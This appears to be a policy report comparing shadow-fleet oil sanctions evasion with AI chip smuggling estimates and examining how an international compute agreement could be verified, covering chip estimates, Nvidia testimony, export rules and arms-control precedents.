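The seaborne series also shows a strange drop of nearly 50% in January 2023, the month after the price cap began, which the study presents as an effect of sanctions. A real drop of that size would have been about three times the 16% cut in seaborne crude caused by the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, and it would have been noticed worldwide. EIA data show that seaborne oil trade instead rose that year, from 78.6 to 80.2 million barrels a day. A gap in some country's reporting seems far more likely.

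The volume of 2.2 million barrels a day is more credible than the percentage. It assumes that every ship sailed full and includes Russian cargoes that may have been legal under the cap, both of which push it up. It leaves out refined products and tankers that broadcast nothing, which pushes it down. An earlier draft by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues gave different figures, 7.8 million tonnes a month and 43%. *Watching Trade from Space*, the radar study of Russian ports, repeats that doubtful percentage as "around two fifths". It gives no volume for the activity that AIS misses.

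Kpler's 6–7% is harder to explain, because it implies a world total of at least 146 million barrels a day and the world produces only about 104 million. Subasic and colleagues don't say what they divided by. Elsewhere they write that 12% of global oil and gas trade moved through shadow and "gray" networks by the third quarter of 2025, which is close to the 13% in the table. They also value the crude that moved this way at more than $100 billion. At $70 a barrel, $100 billion would be about 3.9 million barrels a day, or 9% of seaborne crude. The larger volume may therefore include refined products, or count a cargo again whenever it changes ships, but the report doesn't give enough information to reconcile the figures.

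Much of the gap between the two volumes comes from which ships each source includes. The clustering study covers an average of 555 dark crude tankers, while Kpler's figure covers about 3,300 shadow vessels of several kinds. The volume per ship is similar, at roughly 1.5 million barrels a year in the clustering study and 1.1 million in Kpler's data.

Estimates for Russia alone have the same problem. Subasic and colleagues estimate that 27% of its crude exports used the shadow fleet and non-Western services in the third quarter of 2025, while Wickenden estimates that shadow tankers carried 63% of its seaborne oil in October 2026. Some of the difference may be growth over the year, but the choice of definition affects the result so much that each figure has to be reported with its definition.

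### How many chips

Chip smuggling has no equivalent of the port and customs totals that can reveal errors in estimated percentages for the oil trade. Most public estimates start from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

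CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from a range for each unknown quantity, adds up the result and repeats. It simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud business as a front, order large lots from server builders and divert part of them. The ranges for the number of fronts and the size of their orders come mostly from press reports, so the output is an extrapolation from known cases.

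CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, the figures implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and a dealer who advertised the same server twice would inflate the total.

Epoch AI published the main 2026 estimate in April. Its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because many of the later ones were more powerful than an H100.

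| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

Epoch AI approached the total from two sides. On the resale side it multiplied the number of dealers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then scaled the result up for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. On the diversion side it added up the chips in indictments and investigative reporting, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and corrected for what the cases leave out:

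smuggled = alleged × share that is true ÷ share that anyone detected

The diversion side came to about 530,000. The Super Micro allegations account for 141,000 of the total and the Singapore chip importer Megaspeed for 111,000, but how much of each was diverted is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro group was, and allows that none of the Megaspeed group may have been. A rough calculation that counts three quarters of the Super Micro group, half of the Megaspeed group and all the smaller cases, then takes 80% of the result to adjust for accuracy, gives about 153,000.

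| Assumed share of diversion detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's interval for the diversion side, 180,000 to 1.6 million, has almost the same spread, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from one guess, the detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, where roughly a quarter is detected, and corporate fraud, where a third is. It gives the upper end of its range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, and the random recall described above would be one way to do it.

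The estimate also depends heavily on one disputed case. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of 136,000 chips (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had identified "substantially" all of them. It told officials it had visited eight datacenter operators, but two of those operators said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. With a 25% detection rate, the rough sum gives a total of 430,000 if none of the missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

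The agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it looks because they are not independent. Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS work, and a third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS model and commented on Epoch AI's.

Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the difference would be about 64,000 chips. The comparison can work because smugglers have to deceive the exporting country but have little reason to deceive China, where selling these chips isn't illegal. Customs agencies also differ in how they treat goods in transit and value, so the gap is consistent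 with smuggling but doesn't prove it. The comparison also covers only one route. C4ADS (2026) counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its tally almost certainly fell short of the true volume.

All these estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which was generally legal until recently. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half.

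### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia has better records of where its chips went than any outside analyst, and for years it said they were not being diverted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The following month, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

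Huang changed his position at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told the senators, "regretfully", that he believed people were smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips, as Mollman reported. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He told the committee he had probably become aware around 2025 that this might be happening.

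An admission against a company's interest is strong evidence that smuggling exists, but it doesn't show how much. Senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire, the Council's senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, calls Huang's answers evasive.

Huang's written evidence is more guarded. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he writes that he believes Nvidia sold no restricted chips to a customer "it believed" was diverting them. That wording follows the "knowledge" test in the export rules and doesn't cover what Nvidia's customers did with the chips afterwards. He also writes that Nvidia built its Fleet Intelligence software partly to detect and prevent smuggling, a purpose the company would not confirm to Reuters a year earlier, and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

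In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, says he will demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. Those documents could replace much of the guesswork in the estimates. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. That relationship makes Nvidia's own audit of Megaspeed a poor independent check.

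### What listings did to the oil trade

Governments added more than 686 vessels and 196 companies to sanctions lists in 2025, the most active year on record, according to Subasic and colleagues. Energy exports from Russia, Iran and Venezuela still remained broadly stable from January to October. A year later, sanctioned shadow tankers were still carrying 60% of Russia's seaborne oil.

Russia's income was also rising. Wickenden puts its revenue from fossil fuel exports in October 2026 at 754 million euros a day, the highest since December 2022. The rise came mainly from higher prices after the war with Iran, so revenue is a poor test of the listings. Export volumes are a better test, and they were nearly unchanged. Damage to ports has had more effect than the listings. Tuapse, once Russia's fourth-largest port for refined products, has loaded none since August after months of drone attacks.

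Listings do seem to reduce how much oil the fleet moves. In October 2026, 62 Russian-flagged tankers carried 47% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil and 40 falsely flagged ones carried 3%, so each Russian-flagged ship moved about ten times as much. The falsely flagged ships may be smaller, or carrying Iranian oil instead, but the gap is what one would expect if ships that have to hide wait longer and take longer routes. Kpler's figures also suggest a reduction, with the shadow fleet's volume falling 21% between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figure appeared in December and may cover less than a full year, which would make the real fall smaller.

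Price discounts are another cost, and the evidence on them is thinner. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conjecture that sanctioned producers lose a good deal by paying dark operators and offering buyers a discount, but they didn't estimate the loss because the data are so poor. Subasic and colleagues describe one case in liquefied natural gas. From August 2025, China's Beihai terminal took only sanctioned Russian cargoes, at a discount, apparently so that other terminals could avoid the risk. However, Subasic and colleagues also write that weak enforcement lets many barrels of Russian crude trade near market prices.

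By the paper's own dates, the tanker Aquaris continued its illicit activity for months after the United States listed it on 6 February 2025. That activity peaked in the middle of the year, with repeated loadings at Kharg Island. The paper uses Aquaris to showcase prediction, as a ship whose behaviour revealed it well before regulators acted, but the case is better evidence that a listing can fail to stop a ship.

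Kpler's wider record is better. In October 2025 it flagged 302 vessels as likely targets, and by December governments had sanctioned 42 of them, or 14%. If governments had chosen ships at random from a fleet of 3,300 at the pace of 2025, they would have sanctioned about 3.5% in two months. The data therefore help predict which ships will be sanctioned next, though Kpler sells the service and doesn't report how many newly sanctioned ships it had failed to flag.

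A lower price cap would reduce Russia's revenue only on the cargoes where it is enforced. Wickenden calculates that a cap of 30 dollars a barrel, with lower caps on products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25% in October, or 3.4 billion euros, "if fully enforced". Only 37% of the oil travelled on tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries. If the cap affected only those cargoes, and they earned about the same per barrel as the rest, the cut would be closer to 9%.

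### Why a cap builds a fleet

The economists Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes have modelled how a price cap leads a seller to build up a shadow fleet. Round numbers, which are illustrative and not theirs, show the basic incentive:

yearly gain from a shadow tanker = (market price − cap − extra cost per barrel) × barrels per cargo × cargoes per year

Suppose Urals crude sells at 65 dollars a barrel, shadow shipping costs an extra 8 dollars a barrel, and a tanker carries 700,000 barrels five times a year.

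| Policy | Gain per barrel | Gain per tanker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 44.10 dollars | 12.90 dollars | 45 million dollars |
| Cap at 30 dollars | 27 dollars | 95 million dollars |
| Cap at 44.10 dollars, and a listing halves the ship's voyages | 12.90 dollars | 23 million dollars |
| Full ban on Western services, where unsold oil saves 15 dollars in production costs | 42 dollars | 147 million dollars |

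A seller keeps buying tankers until the next one costs more than it will earn. That takes time, because old tankers become more expensive as the seller buys them up, so a price cap works best at the start and weakens as the fleet grows. The seller also keeps the ships through periods when the oil price is below the cap and the cap has no effect. Tightening the cap, or replacing it with a ban, takes more revenue from cargoes that still use Western services but raises the reward for every shadow tanker. Sanctions listings lower that reward by cutting the number of voyages each tanker makes, which is a reason to tighten the cap and the listings together.

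Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues model a different part of the problem, which is where the oil goes. A sanctioned supplier (Russia) and an unsanctioned one (OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries) each sell to Europe and China, and moving oil between the two markets is costly. In simplified form,

oil sent to a market = (price there ÷ marginal cost)^(1/(ρ − 1)) × usual share × total supply

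The parameter ρ measures how hard it is to redirect oil, and estimates of it are 1.3 for Russia and 1.8 for OPEC. If the price a supplier receives in Europe falls by 10% and nothing else changes, these estimates imply that Russia would cut its European sales by about 30% and OPEC by about 12%.

They then simulate a 30% increase in sanctions on Russian oil in Europe. Russia moves more than 30% of its European supply to China, the Chinese price falls by 3.3%, and the world price stays flat. When they give Russia OPEC's value of ρ, to represent strict enforcement against dark shipping, Russia moves less than 20% and the world price rises significantly. They suggest that this may help explain why governments haven't enforced sanctions harder.

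The argument is plausible and matches the compromise behind the cap, which aimed to keep oil flowing. But the estimates of ρ come from only 22 months of data, and OPEC may have kept its sales steady by choice. The model also treats dark shipping only as greater flexibility, so it can't separate hidden voyages from lawful ones to China. The paper's companion statistical result, that a surge of dark shipping offsets the fall in recorded exports after new sanctions, relies on the doubtful Comtrade series and deserves less weight.

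### Seizures, insurers and flags

A seizure, unlike a listing, takes the ship from its owner. Subasic and colleagues read the American seizure of the Skipper in December 2025 as a sign that enforcement might expand beyond listings, and the boarding of the Bella 1 followed in January 2026. Two full supertankers hold only about four million barrels, less than dark shipping moves in two days, even by the clustering study's lower estimate. Any larger effect has to come from deterring other owners.

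It may also have come from owners changing flags. A coastguard can stop a stateless ship far more easily than one that a government will defend. The Bella 1's crew adopted a Russian flag during the chase, but American forces boarded it anyway. The number of Russian-flagged shadow tankers tripled in the year to October 2026, which is consistent with owners seeking protection, although no source shows why particular owners switched. Those 62 ships now carry about 30% of Russia's seaborne oil. They are easier to identify than ships with forged papers, but harder to stop.

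Governments have also targeted the businesses that keep tankers running. The 196 companies listed in 2025 included traders and insurers, and Subasic and colleagues describe regulators looking at whole networks of brokers, managers and intermediaries. One manager or insurer may serve dozens of ships, so a single listing can disrupt them all, and replacing an insurer that foreign ports accept is harder than repainting a hull. The European Commission's November proposal to block every tanker with Russian insurance goes furthest, but it would have little effect on a ship that sails from Russia to China under a Russian flag and never needs a European port or service.

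### Cutting off a chip buyer

Nvidia's "do not sell" list is the closest thing in the chip trade to a vessel listing, and the result was similar. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reported that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. McGuire suggests that they may have come through Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker, which could buy chips without a licence because the rules didn't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. An internal list binds only the seller that keeps it, while a government listing binds everyone under that government's law.

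A front company is also much cheaper to replace than a tanker. Megaspeed ended 2023 with 5.7 million dollars in cash and 33 million in assets, according to McGuire, and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips with borrowed money. A ship keeps one hull and one IMO number for life, so a listing can follow it, whereas a company can be dissolved and re-registered under a new name in days. Listing names one by one would probably achieve less for chips than it has for tankers, although this is an inference and nobody has compared the two.

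The United States has started to target countries as well as named entities in its chip controls. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and bars Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they couldn't buy. Tanker sanctions shifted in a similar way, from single ships to flag states. The new rule should make the Megaspeed route harder, but smugglers will probably look for a country that isn't on the list.

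Chip smugglers can make large sums compared with the budget for stopping them. Epoch AI's cases include a dealer who bought 4,800 chips for 180 million dollars and sold them for 230 million, a margin of about 10,000 dollars a chip. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about 140 million dollars from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of 55 million.

Other parts of the tanker record apply poorly to chips. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than shipping services, so pressure on a handful of suppliers could achieve more than pressure on shipowners did. A shadow tanker risks being caught on every voyage, and a sanctions listing can still disrupt the next one, whereas a smuggled chip runs that risk once and then computes for years. An indictment two years later cannot undo the computing it has already done.

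Oil sanctions and compute controls also differ in how much leakage they can tolerate. The price cap was meant to reduce Russia's income, so it partly succeeds if it makes most cargoes less profitable, even when 5% or 10% of the world's crude is shipped covertly. The success of a limit on training runs depends on whether anyone can secretly assemble enough chips to exceed it. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that is roughly as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

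## Verifying an international compute agreement

Under export controls, one government tries to trace chips that its own companies sold. A compute agreement would require each government to convince a rival that none of its chips were being used for forbidden work, and most of the evidence would be inside buildings that also hold commercial and military secrets. Nobody has built a system for verifying this, but several groups of researchers have worked out what one would need.

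### Four ways to cheat

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper, Mauricio Baker of the American research organisation RAND and four colleagues start from declarations. States would report their large computing sites and what they ran on them, and inspectors would check the reports. ("Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months.) A state could then cheat in four ways:

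- It misreports what a declared datacenter computed.
- It reports a forbidden run truthfully and hopes that nobody spots the problem.
- It runs secret work in a declared datacenter.
- It keeps chips that it never declared.

A cheat will choose whichever method is hardest to detect, so an agreement is only about as verifiable as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of cheating inside declared datacenters but only 40% of undeclared chips. A sensible cheat would hide chips, so the relevant detection rate would be 40%.

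Tanker tracking is mostly relevant to finding undeclared chips, because it locates ships but rarely establishes what is in their tanks. An inspector in a declared datacenter already knows where the chips are and needs to find out what they are computing.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together address all four kinds of cheating, so in principle it could verify an agreement by itself.

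| Layer | How it works | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a log of what it ran, and may refuse forbidden work | Secure chips, and spot checks for tampering | Attackers have often broken chip security |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that moves between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Devices inside each datacenter, and readable data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
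| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show how much computing took place | Sensors at each site, plus the declared code and data | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Regular private contact with staff | A state can keep the number of accomplices small |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Named employees | Staff may lie convincingly |
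| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | No consent | Third countries can't check the findings |

Some of the chip features already exist, but their record is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

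The sensor layer works like bookkeeping. The state hands over the code, data and intermediate results of each declared job, and a secure computer that both sides trust reruns random pieces to see whether the results roughly match. Sensors show how much computing the site did in total, and inspectors subtract:

unexplained computing = total computing − computing that the declared work needs

A 5% error that is tolerable at one site becomes dangerous across many. For example, if a site with 50,000 chips can account for only 95% of its computing, the work of 2,500 chips remains unexplained. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations takes about 20,000 H100s for two years, so the unexplained computing at eight such sites could be enough for one run.

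The three layers that rely on people and intelligence agencies need no new technology. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might reveal what they know. The same risk helps protect the technical layers, because a state that wanted to sabotage a chip's security would need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it. But a state could vet a small team and watch it closely, and the team can shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering.

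Baker and colleagues list satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too narrow or too easy to get round. In tanker tracking, by contrast, satellite images are the best independent check available. Images could still help indirectly with datacenters. A state that hid a datacenter under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies experienced enough to build it, and the company's staff could report the project.

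### What states could verify now

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. It rates agreements to pool money or chips in a joint project as verifiable today, because the members can see what the project does. It rates rules on what datacenters compute as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI weapons remain hard to verify even then, because an inspector who saw enough of a weapon to confirm compliance might also learn how to defeat it. A limit on training runs is a rule on what datacenters compute, so by this rating it is not yet verifiable.

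One proposed design for datacenters would let a state prove what it computed without showing a rival its model. Each datacenter produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that bind the state to a piece of data without revealing it. Later, the state sends the data itself to a neutral datacenter that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. The codes could come from confidential-computing features in the chips or from new devices in the network.

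This design targets all three kinds of cheating at declared sites. It requires a lot of access, because both sides would inspect the hardware in every relevant datacenter and then monitor it continuously. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss, so small datacenters would need the same inspections and monitoring. They would rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to catch omissions from a state's declarations.

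Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), organise their catalogue by what a government would want to know. Inspectors could locate chips now by entering datacenters, counting the hardware and installing cameras. Remote location tests would need less access but better security in the chips. Inspectors could show that known chips aren't doing a large training run by limiting the connections between them. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep fast links inside the group and get very slow links to everything else, which would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but not to exchange training updates. Inspectors would have to enter and monitor the site, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

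A more ambitious option puts a secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Their third goal is to confirm that the model a government tests is the one its rival uses. Both sides would approve a test program and run it in a sealed part of the chip, where neither could see the other's data. They argue repeatedly that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

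Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones most needed for a treaty, such as meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough chips. On that estimate, if work began in early 2027, the meters would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. He also argues that the hardware would only have to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's equipment does, and wouldn't have to be unbreakable.

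### Checks that fail together

Adding checks helps a great deal if the checks fail independently, because the chance that a violation gets past all of them is then the product of their miss rates. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks that a cheater could evade 20% and 5% of the time, which together would miss 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of violations. Even three checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss only 12.5%.

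Combined checks miss more when one deception can beat several of them, and a determined cheat will look for one that does. If whatever beats one of the three mediocre checks also beats another, those two count as a single check and all three together miss 25%. If the same deception beats all three, they miss 50%, which is no better than one check. In the Oxford example, if everything that beats the 5% check also beats the 20% check, the pair misses 5% and the weaker check adds nothing.

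AIS data and a ship's papers both come from the operator, so they aren't independent evidence. An operator who simulates a call at an Iraqi port can also supply matching documents for Iraqi oil. A satellite image comes from someone else. With the round numbers above, checking a track, a set of papers and an image together would miss 25% of violations.

Even images stop being an independent check if analysts use AIS to choose which ships to photograph. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that images cost more than 3,000 dollars per trip, so an analyst on a budget will buy them mainly for ships that already look suspicious. A convincing false track then defeats all three checks, because nobody orders an image of the ship. Global Fishing Watch avoided this problem in the Black Sea by using routine radar images and looking for any large ship that was missing from its reported position.

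Three checks on chips depend on a secret key stored in the chip: a landmark server times the chip's signed reply, an embassy asks a recalled chip to sign a number, and the chip signs the log of its own work. Anyone who extracted the key could forge all three signatures, and Scher and Thiergart call protecting it the main security issue for remote location tests. Counts at the factory gate, power meters installed by inspectors and interviews with technicians don't depend on the key. Documents can be just as vulnerable when the same people arrange them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a small group arranged the false leases, the relabelled replicas and the "friendly" auditor.

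The six layers share the most weaknesses when it comes to undeclared chips. The technical layers would make chips, or the servers that hold them, unable to run without approval, or would track each chip from the factory. All of these methods require someone to find the chips that already exist. They would therefore miss any stock that dropped out of the records before the agreement, such as the 300,000 to one million chips left unaccounted for in the estimates discussed earlier. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips are only partly redundant for this reason. The layers based on people remain, but a state that vets and watches its staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. The six layers may therefore be only about as effective as three against an old hidden stock.

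### Where oil is a poor guide

Several differences between the two trades affect how much of the tanker experience applies to a compute agreement. These comparisons are inferences, because the proposals draw their precedents from arms control rather than shipping.

A shadow tanker risks detection on every voyage. If each voyage carries a 10% chance of detection and the ship makes five a year, the chance of at least one detection is 41% after one year and 79% after three. A smuggled chip may face that 10% risk only once. Random recalls and timed location tests would create repeated chances of detection, but only for chips on a register.

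Chips are easier to control at the source than oil. Many countries sell oil, but a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could count the output and check whether later declarations add up to that total. Tanker analysts have no such total for the cargoes they track. The count would be an independent check only if the inspected state didn't control the inspectors. China makes its own AI chips, so an agreement would need foreign inspectors at Chinese factories and presumably at the factories that supply the United States.

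Datacenters stay in one place and draw a lot of power, so an analyst can check new images of a suspected site for months, and inspectors can visit it more than once. The tanker Skipper was somewhere else within days. The drawback of a fixed site is that its owner has time to prepare for inspections.

Consent matters more than any of these physical differences. Russia never accepted the price cap, so a tanker that goes silent breaks no agreement with the coalition. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI. An agreement can also ban conduct that interferes with verification. The START treaty on nuclear arms required each side to broadcast its missile-test measurements openly so that the other could receive them, rather like a duty to leave AIS on.

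Consent also allows compromises over secrecy. A state may not want a rival to know where its military chips are. Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic escrow, in which the state deposits a sealed list of its sites at the start and opens individual entries later, on its own schedule or when challenged. It can't secretly change the list in the meantime. The weakness is that a false entry may go unnoticed until somebody asks to see it.

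The governments that sign an agreement would also be the most able to evade it. The people accused in the Super Micro case had to get past their employer's compliance staff, foreign customs and American investigators, whereas a government that wanted to hide a datacenter could give orders to the grid operator, the customs service and the police. It could also take chips apart without time pressure, and Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines any control built into hardware.

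The tanker record probably makes catching a state that violates a compute agreement look easier than it would be. Russia's government backs part of the shadow fleet, including the tankers of its state company Sovcomflot. But those ships have to cross open sea and unload in foreign ports, so outsiders can track them with satellites and port records, whereas a state can keep a hidden datacenter inside its own borders.

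### Renting chips abroad

Oil has to be delivered before a refinery can use it, but a company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia over the internet. For a long time, American rules did not prevent this. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or parents in China, wherever those companies operate, but it let datacenters already in operation keep running. The November rule goes further, and BIS (2026) described the rule's aim as preventing firms from using datacenters in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

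Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls hardware sales. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to classify chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single site or to "linked" datacenters that pool their resources and work as one. Datacenters that already exceed it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

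The threshold is fairly tight. Assembling the 20,000 H100s in Parshall's example would take 27 unlinked datacenters with just under 760 chips each, and connecting them for one training run might turn them into linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Checking compliance with a compute limit is harder than setting one. Location tests and satellite images can miss a violation in a rented datacenter because every chip can be at its licensed location. The evidence is in the operator's customer accounts, where a front company can hide a Chinese parent as easily as on an end-use statement. Operators collect detailed billing records, including the number and type of chips and the hours used. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but each set covers only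 one provider and leaves out chips that a company runs for itself.

Controls are also easier to enforce on rented chips than on smuggled ones, because the operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer the same day, whereas nobody can switch off a server that has disappeared into China. The United States and China therefore couldn't verify a compute agreement alone. States that host large datacenters, such as Malaysia, would have to join or at least open their operators' records.

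### Three inspections or seven

Even a good verification system leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

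A calculation would not have settled the matter anyway. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 doubtful tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections a year would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A government that thought a few secret tests would change little could accept a 28% chance, while one that feared them could find 55% too low.

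Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side stressed the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar arguments about computing. An underwater datacenter or a training run spread over a thousand small sites could become grounds for rejecting an agreement, whether or not either is feasible.

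He also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves its rival with more doubt and leads it to ask for more access. AI makes the problem worse because software may be able to infer a laboratory's schedule, or a country's capacity to mobilise, from harmless-looking compliance data. The inspected state must also consider what future systems could infer from data its rival stores today.

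The neutral datacenter is one answer, since it releases only test results. Daley wants a broader guarantee, which he calls filterability, under which the inspected state could confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

Another reply is to propose a less demanding agreement. His own example is one in which Washington and Beijing would declare training runs above a threshold in advance, without capping them. If a run went undetected, the other side would lose some warning, but this wouldn't defeat the agreement's whole purpose, so both could tolerate more doubt about compliance. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would still have little reason to sign.

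States have accepted very different levels of doubt about compliance in past arms agreements. They took decades to agree to a ban on chemical weapons, and did so only after solving the verification problem, according to Harack and colleagues. They signed the ban on biological weapons with no verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see AI as decisive, they will probably want verification closer to that of the chemical weapons ban.

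Joint testing can narrow the disagreement before negotiators take fixed positions. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. Negotiators of a compute agreement wouldn't have that long, so Daley proposes short cycles in which both countries test what a method detects and what information it leaks.

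They would also need a procedure for doubtful findings. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. The US Treasury's mistaken listing of the tanker Kallista, which took two months to reverse, shows why the early steps matter. A similar mistake between parties to a compute agreement could end the agreement.

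### The closing window

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can still restrain AI by controlling computing power but are losing that ability. He works at MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty that would leave clusters of up to about 16 H100s unregistered. His argument rests partly on the spread of hardware. Smuggled chips have no formal records, states may refuse to open military datacenters, and some may refuse all inspections.

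It also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates of the yearly reduction in computing power needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 16 chips could do the same work after about eight years of threefold gains, or just over two years of sixtyfold gains. Faster chips would shorten both periods, while the limited memory of a small cluster would lengthen them.

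Some of these losses would be permanent. A model that needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Barnett doubts that any state could prove it had deleted every copy. Inspectors who find a secret datacenter after the training run is over can't undo the run, and Daley writes that such late detection provides information but not a warning.

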